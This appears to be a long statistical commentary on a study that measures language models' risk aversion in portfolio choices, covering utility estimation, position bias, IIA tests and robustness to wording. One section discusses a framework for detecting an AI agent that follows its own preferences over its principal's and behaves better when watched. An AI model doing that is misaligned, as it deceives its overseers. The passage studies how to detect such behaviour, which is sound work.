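Every β is positive and statistically significant, so all twelve models are risk averse under this formula. The highest β is 3.7 times the lowest. For a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, Qwen 3 8B accepts one more percentage point of standard deviation in exchange for about 0.20 percentage points of extra return, while Ministral requires about 0.88. In the units used in finance textbooks, the coefficients of risk aversion range from about 0.6 to 2.3.

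With Ministral's β, the quadratic function also peaks at a return of only 44%. Many of the riskier portfolios on the grid, which have standard deviations of up to 55%, are quite likely to return more than that.

The scale κ varies much more across models than risk aversion does. Gemma 4's κ is 38 times Llama 3.1 8B's. At temperature 1, Gemma 4 would almost certainly choose a portfolio that is better by ten points of utility, while Llama 3.1 8B would still choose the worse one about 40% of the time.

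GPT-4o mini's reported standard error for κ is 0.058, almost ten times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 0.006. This is puzzling because the two models have the same β to three decimals and similar values of κ, and the design gives each the same menus and number of answers. GPT-4o mini's answers may have carried much less information, for example because a strong preference for one label made more of them predictable. Buchanan and Foster may also have calculated the two standard errors differently. The published table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

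The measures of fit in the fourth column are not comparable between the two groups. R² is the share of the variation in the logit gaps that the formula accounts for, and it would be 1 if the formula were exactly right. For counted answers, the most common pseudo-R² is

1 − ln L / ln L₀,

where L is the likelihood of the fitted model and L₀ the likelihood of one that gives every menu the same probability. This can be low even when the formula is exactly right. If a model chooses A 70% of the time on half the menus and 30% on the other half, and the formula predicts both figures perfectly, the pseudo-R² is only 0.12, because individual answers remain hard to predict.

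Claude 4.6 Sonnet has the smallest κ of the closed models, so its answers should vary more from draw to draw. Its 0.425 is therefore not evidence that the formula fits it half as well as it fits Qwen or Gemma. To find out whether the formula also fits Sonnet poorly, a researcher could compare the log-likelihood of the real answers with the log-likelihood expected if the formula were right, which is the sum of n[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] over the menus.

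### What the estimates predict for one menu

The two Qwen models are below the threshold of 0.0040 for the 6%/12% menu and lean toward the riskier portfolio, while the other five open-weight models are above it and lean toward the safer one.

How strongly the models prefer the safer portfolio also depends on κ, the number of logits each point of utility is worth. Gemma 4 and Ministral choose the safer portfolio with almost the same probability, 71% and 74%, although Ministral's β is 2.5 times as high. For Gemma 4, the safer portfolio is better by 0.62 points of utility and κ is 1.48, which gives a gap of 0.92 logits. For Ministral, it is better by 10.9 points, but κ is only 0.098, so the gap is 1.06 logits. Because Gemma 4's κ is about 15 times as high, the choice probabilities hide most of the difference in risk aversion.

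Another menu reveals a difference between the two models that the first menu does not. If the choice is between a 4% return with a 10% standard deviation and an 8% return with a 20% standard deviation, the formula predicts that Gemma 4 will choose the safer portfolio about 3% of the time and Ministral about 50%.

A β rounded to 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, and the favored portfolio in this menu changes at a value within that range. The table is therefore too imprecise to determine which portfolio the closed models Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini would favor. The main table also rounds Gemma 4's β to 0.004, and using that figure instead of 0.004464 would lower the fitted probability of the safer portfolio from 71% to 47%.

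The model's answer to a single prompt also depends on which portfolio comes first. Across the estimation menus, label A adds an average of 1.38 logits for Qwen 3 14B. If it adds the same amount here, the model chooses the safer portfolio 67% of the time when it is labeled A and 11% of the time when it is labeled B. The 33% in the table is the probability without this label effect.

The fitted probabilities are also less certain than an R² above 0.9 suggests. Most of the estimation menus are far from a tie, so the gaps vary widely, and even a small unexplained share of that variation can mean errors of several tenths of a logit or more. If Qwen 3 14B's gaps have a root-mean-square size of 6 logits, an R² of 0.936 leaves a typical error of about 1.5 logits. The fitted gap on the 6%/12% menu is only 0.7 logits in favor of the riskier portfolio, so errors of up to 1.5 logits in either direction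 would put the probability of choosing the safer one anywhere from 10% to 69%. For an open-weight model, the researcher can avoid this uncertainty by running the menu and reading the logits.

### Pooling two-option and three-option menus

Buchanan and Foster estimated β from two-option menus only. They used three-option menus to test independence of irrelevant alternatives, and later when they retrained Llama 3.1 8B. But the same formula applies to a menu of any size, so a researcher could estimate β from both kinds of menu together.

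For a three-option menu, the probability of option i at temperature 1 is

P(i) = exp[a(i) + κ₃V(i)] / Σ exp[a(j) + κ₃V(j)],

where the sum runs over the three options, κ₃ is the scale for three-option menus, and a(i) is the advantage of the slot that option i occupies. Only differences between slots matter, so the researcher sets the third slot's advantage to zero. If Y(i) is the number of times the model chose option i, the menu adds Σ Y(i) ln P(i) to the log-likelihood.

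Suppose β is 0.005, κ₃ is 0.5, no slot has an advantage, and the third option on the 6%/12% menu has a 4% return and a 45% standard deviation. The utilities are 4.7, 3.3 and −6.2, so the model chooses the safer portfolio 66.8% of the time, the riskier one 32.9% and the third option 0.3%.

To pool the data, the researcher adds the two log-likelihoods together. Writing κ₂ for the scale of two-option menus, the total is

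ln L = Σ [Y ln p + (n − Y) ln(1 − p)] + Σ Σ Y(i) ln P(i).

The first sum runs over two-option menus, where p depends on κ₂ and β. The double sum runs over three-option menus and their options, where P(i) depends on κ₃ and the same β. Each kind of menu has its own position terms.

With separate scales, a third option can change κ without changing β. If the two-option slopes are 0.5 and −0.0025 and the three-option slopes are 0.3 and −0.0015, both slopes shrink by 40%, but β is 0.005 in both cases. A researcher who compared only the slopes on R would wrongly conclude that the model cares less about risk when it has three options. One who used a single scale for all the menus could get β wrong, as in the breakfast example, where κ differed between two menus.

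The pooled model can be tested because it has only three parameters (κ₂, κ₃ and β) to reproduce the four slopes obtained by fitting the two kinds of menu separately. If the three-option slopes were 0.3 and −0.0024, β would be 0.008 for those menus, and no choice of scales could reconcile that with 0.005. The researcher can fit the data once with a common β and once with a separate β for each kind of menu. If separate values raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, she can reject a common β at the 5% level. She can test whether the scale has changed in the same way, by comparing a fit in which κ₂ and κ₃ are equal with one in which they can differ.

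With open-weight models, the researcher has logits instead of choice counts, so she can use a regression instead of a likelihood. She can average the logit gap between two portfolios over all six orders of the three-option menu, then regress these averages and the corrected gaps from two-option menus together on Δμ and ΔR. If she uses more than one gap from the same menu, she should treat their errors as correlated, because the gaps share logits.

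A three-option menu would give more information about β if the third portfolio's return and risk were between those of the other two, because the model would have to weigh it against both. The menus from the independence test are less useful here because their third portfolio is always dominated. A model with a reasonably large κ₃ would rarely choose it, so sampled answers would add little information beyond the choice between the original two.

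## What the test scores say about the estimates

A low score on one of the six tests weakens some estimates more than others. Each axiom supports a particular assumption used to derive β from the logits, and a model can violate some axioms without affecting β.

| Axiom | Assumption it supports | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The researcher can ignore every token except the labels | Whether the labels or the portfolios drive the choice |
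| Reflexivity | Label effects are absent or small enough to correct | Whether they stay small when the portfolios differ |
| Monotonicity | κ is positive | How large β is |
| Transitivity | One V ranks the portfolios in every menu | Whether V is quadratic |
| Continuity | An indifference point exists on each path | Whether it lies where V predicts |
| IIA | V and κ are the same with two and three options | Whether they are the same with ten |

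Completeness matters if the missing answers would differ from the measured ones. Suppose a model puts 76% of its probability on the labels and favors the safer portfolio there by 55 to 45. It starts its other answers with an asterisk and then picks the riskier portfolio four times out of five. Overall, it would choose the safer portfolio only 47% of the time, so the label odds would be wrong about which portfolio it prefers. Llama 3.1 70B is the only model in the study with this much probability on other tokens.

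Monotonicity determines the sign of κ. If A dominates B, Δμ is positive and ΔR is negative, so the predicted gap κ(Δμ − βΔR) has the same sign as κ for any β of zero or more. An IIA failure limits the menus to which the estimate of β applies, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because Buchanan and Foster estimated β from two-option menus only. The estimate probably applies less well as menus grow. When Rajput and colleagues added unrelated categories to the list, the shift in the log odds rose from 0.26 with 4 categories to 1.02 with 255.

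A model could pass all six tests and still have a utility function that isn't quadratic. Suppose it always answers with a label, has no position bias, and has logits proportional to V = μ − 0.25σ, which penalizes the standard deviation rather than its square. It ranks portfolios consistently and prefers dominant ones, and adding a third option doesn't change its odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. Under this V, a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation ties with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. A researcher who fits the quadratic formula to that tie gets a β of 0.0057. A 5% return with a 35% standard deviation also ties with a 10% return and a 55% standard deviation, but fitting this tie gives a β of 0.0027, so the estimated β would depend on which menus the researcher chose.

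The tests would also miss a κ that varied between pairs of portfolios. The monotonicity, transitivity and continuity tests use only the signs of the gaps, which are the same for any positive κ. The IIA test compares the same two portfolios with and without a third, so it wouldn't detect a κ of 1 for one pair and 0.3 for another.

### The scores in points of return

Both the IIA and the reflexivity index depend on κ. Buchanan and Foster write each of them as

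2/[1 + exp((κ/τ) × |shift in V|)],

where the shift is the change in the utility difference between two portfolios (for IIA) or the utility difference between two identical portfolios (for reflexivity). A shift worth one percentage point of return gives a score of 0.98 if κ is 0.04, as for Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.36 if κ is 1.5, as for Gemma 4. The scores also depend on temperature. At temperature 2, Gemma 4's IIA score would rise from 0.12 to roughly 0.4, with exactly the same logits.

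To compare models in points of return, a researcher can invert the index and divide by κ. At temperature 1,

|D| = ln(2/I − 1), and the shift in V is |D|/κ,

where I is the IIA score. The last two columns of the table show the results, which are not from the paper.

| Model | IIA score | Shift in logits | Shift in points of return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
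| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.5 |

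Gemma 4 has the worst score, but adding a dominated portfolio shifts its utility difference by only about 1.8 points, compared with about 4.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best score. Gemma 4 is the least stable by logit shift, which measures how much the odds change at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B is less stable than Gemma 4 by the shift in points, which measures how close two portfolios must be for a third to reverse the model's preference between them.

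As before, inverting an average score gives only a lower limit on the average shift. Suppose the third portfolio changes nothing on half the menus and shifts the gap by 3 logits on the other half. The average score is 0.55, which inverts to a shift of 0.98 logits, although the true average is 1.5. The error can be larger when the score is close to zero. If Gemma 4's shifts vary widely between menus, its true average could be 6.2 logits rather than 2.7, which would equal Llama 3.1 8B's. Averaging |D|/κ over the menus would avoid this problem. For GPT and Claude, sampling noise also inflates the shifts.

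### Three models trained to different scales

Another experiment by Buchanan and Foster shows how much of an IIA failure the scale, κ, can explain on its own. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same nearly risk-neutral preference (β = 0.0001) but different values of κ. The training set the scale successfully, and the IIA score fell as κ rose. The last two columns of the table are not from the paper.

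| Target κ | Estimated κ | IIA score | Score if the shift in V stayed fixed | Shift in points of return |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.948 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.003 | 0.857 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3.991 | 0.496 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

If the third portfolio always shifted V by the same 0.10 points, a κ of 4 would give a score of about 0.80. The actual score is 0.496, so the scale accounts for only about a third of the fall. Variation in the shift between menus cannot account for the rest. If every menu kept its shift from κ = 1, this variation would raise the predicted score above 0.80, because the index falls more slowly once a shift is large.

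The shift itself therefore grew as κ increased. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a model with a larger scale is more sensitive to the content of each option, so adding an option changes how it evaluates the others. The training could also be responsible, because the largest change in κ may have been the hardest to learn precisely. The original model's κ was 0.039, so reaching a κ of 4 meant making the model about a hundred times as responsive to return. The experiment had only one model at each scale, so it can't separate these explanations or rule out that some of the difference is chance variation between training runs.

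### Do IIA and reflexivity failures share a cause?

Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both failures. The scores gave little support to this, but the shifts in logits do correlate among the seven open-weight models. Inverting the models' reflexivity scores in the same way gives the gap in logits between two identical portfolios. Gemma 4's score rounds to zero, so its gap is at least 10.6 logits. If its gap is set to 10.6, the correlation between the two shifts is 0.74.

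This does not require a shared cause, because a model with a large κ tends to have large gaps of every kind. When both shifts are divided by κ, their correlation is −0.31. The negative sign depends heavily on Gemma 2, which has the smallest position effect in points of return and the largest IIA shift, so it is weak evidence that one failure tends to be larger when the other is smaller. But the correlation does not support the claim that the failures rise and fall together.

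The trained models give more direct evidence that position bias is not necessary for an IIA failure. The model with a κ of 4 has an IIA score of only 0.496, but its reflexivity score is 0.996, which means it treats identical portfolios almost equally. As κ rose from 1 to 4, reflexivity improved slightly while IIA worsened. An earlier version trained toward a β of 0.0045 likewise has a reflexivity score of 0.997 and an IIA score of 0.587.

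The results for Jev, the commercial model that Rajput and colleagues tested, provide similar evidence. Over all the texts, moving a category from second place to first changed its average probability by less than one percentage point. Yet every added category shifted Jev's log odds, and the position of the added category mattered. A category similar to the wrong answer shifted the log odds toward the right one by 0.18 logits when it came first and by 0.10 when it came last. Position can therefore make an IIA violation larger even in a model with almost no general preference for the first option.

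### How often position decides the choice

Position bias also varies with the menu. When Qwen 3 14B chooses between two identical portfolios, its logits for the two options differ by about 7.7, which is worth about 12 points of return. On the estimation menus, label A adds an average of only 1.4 logits, or about 2 points. The table compares these figures for all seven open-weight models. The first column of numbers comes from inverting the reflexivity scores and shows only the size of the gap. In the second column, a negative number means the model favors label B on average. The last two columns show how often position decided the choice.

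| Model | Gap between identical portfolios | Average label effect | Tradeoff menus | Equal-utility menus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.38 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 0.30 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | at least 10.6 | −0.57 | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.38 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.72 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.17 | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.59 | 15% | 59% |

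Buchanan and Foster measured how often position determines a model's choice by counting the pairs of mirrored menus on which the model favored the same label both times. This happens when the label effect is larger than the preference between the portfolios. A small label effect can therefore determine many choices for a model with a small κ, because its preferences between portfolios are also small in logits. Llama 3.1 8B has an average label effect of only 0.17 logits, but position determines its choice on 14% of tradeoff menus. Gemma 4's average effect is more than three times as large, yet position determines its choice on only 4% of them.

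Pooled over the seven models, position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio dominated the other, 14% of the pairs that required a tradeoff between return and risk, and 42% of the pairs that the researchers had constructed to have equal utility. The average size of the position-corrected gap, which measures strength of preference, was 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 logits for these three types of menu. Two portfolios with exactly equal V should have a corrected gap of zero, so the 1.8-logit average means that either the constructed pairs were only roughly equal or the formula for V left out something that influenced the models' choices.

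The 14% and the 42% in Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradict their claim that position bias has no economic consequence, because the two portfolios on those menus were different. The size of the loss depends on whose preferences are used to measure it. By the model's own V, the loss is small, because a label effect of 1.4 logits can overturn Qwen 3 14B's choice only if the portfolios are within about 2.2 points of each other. An investor with other preferences could lose more. For example, a model with a β of 0.004 is almost indifferent on the 6%/12% menu, so the order of the options could easily decide which one it picks, but the riskier portfolio is 5.9 points worse for an investor with a β of 0.008.

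Mirroring removes the label effect from β as long as the effect is the same on a menu and its mirror, even if it differs between menus. When Buchanan and Foster sorted randomly drawn menus into thirds by predicted difficulty, the average label effect differed between thirds by 0.07 logits for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.90 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B, the average changed sign, from 0.30 on the estimation menus to about −0.99 on random ones. The estimates for the closed models rely on a single intercept, so they are more exposed to such variation.

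Even if β is unbiased, the label effect remains when a user asks the model to choose only once. To account for it, she can present the options in both orders, then average the gaps if the model is open-weight or treat a disagreement as a tie if it is closed. Asking the model to reason first may not help. When Buchanan and Foster had models explain themselves before answering, the average label effect grew in size in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, it grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits.

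### Comparing estimates from full and reduced menus

Econometricians often test IIA through the estimated parameters instead of the odds. In a well-known test, Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, estimate the parameters from all the choices, then drop one option and everyone who chose it, and estimate them again. If IIA holds and the utility function is right, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. For a single parameter b, the test statistic is

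T = (b_reduced − b_full)² / (s²_reduced − s²_full),

where each s is a standard error. The formula subtracts the variances because the two estimates share data and the full sample is more precise. If β is 0.0050 with a standard error of 0.0003 in the full sample, and 0.0062 with a standard error of 0.0005 in the reduced one, T is 9. This exceeds 3.84, so the researcher rejects the logit model at the 5% level.

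Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households, each with an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on operating cost almost tripled, while the coefficient on purchase cost stayed the same. The implied discount rate, at which households weigh future running costs against the purchase price, fell from about 120% to about 40% a year. T was 20.9 with six parameters compared, so they rejected the model at the 1% level. They warned that the rejection could mean that IIA fails, the model uses the wrong variables, or both.

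The economist Rouwendal argues in a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper that tests of this kind reveal only errors in the systematic part of utility, not failures of IIA. Whether or not the argument holds for human choices, it clearly holds for a language model's choices from a fixed set of three-option prompts. The softmax rule guarantees IIA within each prompt, so dropping the answers that chose C leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. If the full and reduced estimates differ by more than chance would explain, V or the position terms must be wrong. For example, the quadratic formula might accurately describe a model's choices between two attractive portfolios but exaggerate the model's dislike of a dominated one.

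To test whether a third option changes the parameters, the researcher needs separate two-option and three-option prompts. The two samples are then independent, so she must add the variances in the denominator instead of subtracting them. With the same numbers, T falls from 9 to 4.2. The difference between the estimates could still come from the longer text of the three-option prompt, so she would also need the control prompts that include an unavailable Option C.

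The original version also has practical problems. The difference in variances can be negative in a finite sample, which makes T meaningless. Hausman and McFadden report that this happened occasionally and suggest another way to calculate the variances. In their simulated example, with 1,000 observations, one version of the test rejected a true model almost exactly as often as it should. But Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, describes later simulations in which the rejection rates were often far from their nominal level, even in large samples.

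### IIA violations as a sign of the AI's own utility

IIA violations might also reveal that an AI agent has preferences of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that chooses for a human principal. With probability c, which he calls compliance, the agent follows the principal's preferences, and otherwise it follows its own. (He writes α for c.) The probability that it picks option x from menu S is

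P(x, S) = c × u(x)/Σu + (1 − c) × v(x)/Σv,

where the sums run over the options in S. The principal's u and the agent's v assign a positive number to each option, as in Luce's rule, so they correspond to exp(κV) in the logit formula.

Each part of the mixture satisfies IIA, but the mixture generally does not. A new option takes a different share of choices from the principal's part than from the agent's, which changes how much each part counts in the choice between the original options. Suleymanov proves that IIA holds on all menus only if c is 0 or 1, or if v is proportional to u. So if his model is right, a violation means that the agent's preferences differ from its principal's and that the agent follows the principal only part of the time. The absence of violations is less informative, because an agent that ignores its principal completely also satisfies IIA.

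If the researcher can observe the principal's choices as well, she can calculate compliance from one IIA violation. Write H for the principal's choice probabilities, S for the full menu and T for a smaller one:

c = [P(x,S)P(y,T) − P(y,S)P(x,T)] / [P(x,S)H(y,T) + H(x,S)P(y,T) − P(x,T)H(y,S) − H(x,T)P(y,S)].

In Suleymanov's example, the principal chooses x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the agent chooses each with probability 1/3. When only x and y are available, the principal picks x with probability 3/5 and the agent with probability 7/15. The formula gives (1/45)/(2/45), so c is 1/2. Subtracting the principal's half from the agent's choices and doubling the remainder gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for x, y and z, so the agent's own ranking is the reverse of the principal's.

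If the researcher sees only the agent's choices, she can usually recover both utilities, u and v, from menus built from at least four options, but she can't tell which one is the agent's. Swapping u and v and replacing the compliance c with 1 − c produces the same choices. Suleymanov proposes comparing compliance in the laboratory and in the field to detect an agent that behaves better when someone is watching. This is difficult because a compliance of 0.75 in the field would look the same as 0.25 with the utilities swapped.

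The assumption that only a mixture of preferences can violate IIA is the weak point for language models. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models which portfolio they preferred, without describing a principal, and all twelve violated IIA. The Llama models they trained toward a single known utility function also violated it. So violations need not reflect a conflict between a principal's preferences and the model's own.

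The mixture also limits how large a violation can be. Adding an option can only take probability away from the existing ones, and the total it takes is its own probability, q. If the less popular of the two original options had probability p before, their log odds can change by at most −ln(1 − q/p). With a q of 0.1% and a p of 5%, the limit is 0.02 logits. The unrelated categories that Rajput and colleagues added took no more than 0.1%, and both original categories had received at least 5% in a preliminary run, so a mixture could explain only about a tenth of the shift in Jev's log odds. In the survey example from *Measuring the Machine*, removing an answer lowers the probability of "very important", which can't happen in a mixture of this kind.

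The same limit applies to the dominated portfolios. To produce Gemma 4's average shift of at least 2.7 logits, the dominated portfolio would have to take at least 93% as much probability as the less popular original portfolio had. At the average gap of 6.1 logits on dominance menus, a model would pick the dominated portfolio only about 0.2% of the time. A mixture could therefore explain a shift this large only on very lopsided menus, where the less popular original portfolio was chosen almost as rarely as the dominated one.

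Position bias can make a perfectly aligned agent appear to have preferences of its own. Suppose the agent has the principal's preferences from Suleymanov's example, but the first option gets a bonus that multiplies its odds by 1.5 in two-option prompts and by 2 in three-option prompts. The options always appear in the order x, y, z. The formula gives a compliance of 0.91 when comparing the full menu with {x, y}, 0.80 with {x, z}, and 0.67 with {y, z}, although the agent has no separate preferences that could reduce it.

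The disagreement between these figures is useful because Suleymanov's model requires c to be the same for every pair of menus that violates IIA. A researcher should therefore calculate c from several pairs before concluding that an agent has its own utility. She should also average the log odds over all orders of the options and repeat the menus without information about the principal. If the violations are just as large without a principal, partial compliance does not explain them.

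## Checking the estimates against new wordings, new menus and a known answer

A β estimated from one prompt and one set of menus is of little use if it changes with details that should not matter. To check the estimates for their open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt, drew the menus at random, and had the models reason in writing before answering. They also trained a model toward a β they chose, to see whether the regression would recover it. They ran none of these checks on the closed models.

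### Three wordings of the same menus

The compact prompt drops most of the original sentences and puts each portfolio on one line, as a label followed by two numbers. The neutral prompt keeps full sentences but tells the model it is comparing two portfolios and should select the one it prefers. The portfolios are the same under all three wordings. The table gives the estimates of β. Its last column, which is not from the paper, shows each model's highest estimate divided by its lowest.

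| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 1.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 60 |

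With the original wording, the most risk-averse model has a β 3.7 times that of the least risk-averse one. Rewording alone changes β by a factor of at least 1.5 in five of the seven models, so much of the apparent difference between models could come from the prompt. Ministral, the clearest case, has the highest β under the original wording but ranks fourth of seven under each of the others. Averaging each model's β over the three wordings reduces the ratio of highest to lowest from 3.7 to 2.1.

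The order of the models by risk aversion also changes with the wording. The rank correlation between the original and compact wordings is 0.14, and between the original and neutral wordings it is 0.57. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, only nine have the same order under all three wordings. For example, both Qwen models are less risk averse than Gemma 4, Gemma 2 and Ministral under all three, but none of the nine pairs includes Llama 3.1 8B.

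The reported standard errors don't account for the choice of wording. Even for Gemma 4, the steadiest model, β is more than seven standard errors higher under the neutral wording than under the original.

Under the compact wording, Llama 3.1 8B's β falls from 0.0091 to 0.00015 because the model nearly ignores the standard deviation. Its response to return falls by about half (κ goes from 0.039 to 0.020), but its response to risk falls by 99%. It still has a perfect monotonicity score, because always favoring the higher return is enough to pass that test. The standard error of the new β rounds to 0.0001, so the estimate may not differ significantly from zero. The finding that every model is risk averse therefore depends on the wording in this model's case.

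The original estimate of β rests on only the 200 menu pairs that passed the filters, but this small sample doesn't explain why the estimate was high. When Buchanan and Foster used the original wording with randomly drawn menus, all 680 pairs passed and β was 0.0096.

A sixtyfold change in β also affects choices less than its size suggests. Llama 3.1 8B has such a small κ that its fitted probability of choosing the safer portfolio on the 6%/12% menu falls only from 57% to 47%. Ministral's falls from 74% to 51%. Qwen 3 14B's β changes much less, but its probability goes from 33% under the original wording to 48% under the compact one and 15% under the neutral one. A researcher who wants to predict choices should compare these probabilities as well as the values of β.

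Wording doesn't always matter this much. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a check in which Llama 3.3 70B compared pairs of countries, giving 63,000 answers under each of two wordings. Paraphrasing the instructions shifted the model's stated preferences far less than changing the kind of text it was writing, such as a news article or a Reddit post. But that model had up to 768 tokens for reasoning, while the portfolio models had to answer immediately.

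Rewording the prompt barely changes how some newer models choose in a simple gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens (a play currency) or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a model values as much as the gamble. They then tried 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence that should not affect the choice.

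With the most unusual fifth of the variants excluded, the certainty equivalents of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 varied by at most 0.004 tokens. Claude Opus 5's varied by 0.86 tokens across the rewrites and 0.91 across the extra sentences. These figures measure variation, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the stable models simply calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. A model that does this has a β near zero. Its stability comes from following one rule of arithmetic, so we can infer little from it about whether a model that weighs risk would do so consistently.

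Models can also give stable answers without following expected value. In stories where a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models stayed cautious and their normalized certainty equivalents moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 under rewording. When the prompt left the consequences of a low outcome open, they moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The portfolio prompt also leaves the consequences open, since it gives no stakes or purpose. If the same explanation applies, some of the instability in β arises because the prompt gives the model no clear basis for deciding.

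### Menus drawn at random

The second check keeps the original wording but replaces the D-optimal menus with menus drawn at random from the same pool, in which no portfolio dominates the other. The changes in the table are calculated from the published estimates.

| Model | κ, random menus | Change in κ | Change in β | R², random menus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.03 | +37% | +5% | 0.69 |
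| Qwen 3 14B | 0.87 | +38% | −10% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.46 | +47% | +1% | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.34 | +35% | +2% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | +25% | +6% | 0.61 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.13 | +32% | −12% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | +7% | +5% | 0.71 |

Here β changes little, by at most 12%, and the models keep their ranking by β except that the two Qwen models, which were close together, trade places. But κ rises in every model, by more than a third in four of them, and R² falls from a range of 0.89–0.98 to a range of 0.48–0.71.

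A likely reason is that logit gaps grow more slowly when the difference in utility is large. Suppose a model's gap grows by 1 logit per point of utility for the first 4 points and by half a logit per point after that. On menus with a difference of 4 points, the gap is 4 logits, so the estimated κ is 1. On menus with a difference of 12 points, the gap is 8 logits, so the estimated κ is 0.67. D-optimal selection favors menus whose portfolios are far apart, so it would give the lower estimate, while random menus would give one closer to 1.

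Flattening would also explain why β is stable. If flattening depends only on the total difference in utility, it does not move the points where two portfolios tie, and those points determine β. Random menus would then change the scale but leave the rate of exchange between return and risk nearly the same.

The fall in R² is weaker evidence that the formula is wrong, because R² depends on how much the gaps vary. With a typical error of 1.5 logits, R² is 0.94 when the root-mean-square gap is 6 logits, as in the earlier example, but 0.64 when it is 2.5 logits. The errors could therefore be equally large on both sets of menus.

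The flattening seems to depend on how different the portfolios are, either in utility or in return and risk, rather than on a ceiling on the logits. Gemma 4's κ is about 16 times Ministral's, so its logit gaps are much larger and should reach any common ceiling far sooner. Yet κ rises by a similar proportion in both models, 37% and 32%.

A language model's κ could be smaller on menus that cover a wide range of outcomes, as Breitmoser's evidence suggests for people, even when the difference in utility is modest. A researcher could test this with menus that have nearly equal differences in utility but very different ranges. With a β of 0.004, a 10% return with a 15% standard deviation is 5.2 points better than a 4% return with a 10% standard deviation, and an 18% return with a 50% standard deviation is 5.1 points better than a 2% return with a 10% standard deviation. The gaps should be about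 the same if only the utility difference matters, but the second should be smaller if the range also matters.

The quadratic formula could also have the wrong shape. A model whose utility rises less with each additional point of return would seem to have a lower κ on menus with large differences in return. This would usually change β as well, so the small changes in β are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out. Fitting κ separately to close and lopsided menus, or adding a curved term to the regression, would show where the straight line fits poorly.

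The choice of κ affects the fitted probabilities even when β hardly changes. Using the estimates from random menus raises Gemma 4's fitted probability of choosing the safer portfolio on the 6%/12% menu from 71% to 88% and lowers Qwen 3 14B's from 33% to 20%. Since this menu is close to a tie for both models, the random-menu figures are probably the better predictions.

Both sets of menus come from the same grid, so they don't test whether β applies to outcomes of a different size. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles in dollars. Each gamble paid 50% more or 50% less than its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the largest gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed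 close to risk neutral at every size.

No single β in the quadratic formula fits such a pattern. Giving up 5% of a $10 gamble implies a β of about 0.014 per dollar, and utility then peaks at $35, so the formula can't give sensible predictions for $10 million. A researcher should therefore report the range of outcomes along with β and not extrapolate far beyond that range.

### Reasoning in writing before the answer

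For the third check, Buchanan and Foster told four of the models to explain their reasoning before giving a label.

| Model | κ, direct answer | κ, with reasoning | β, direct answer | β, with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
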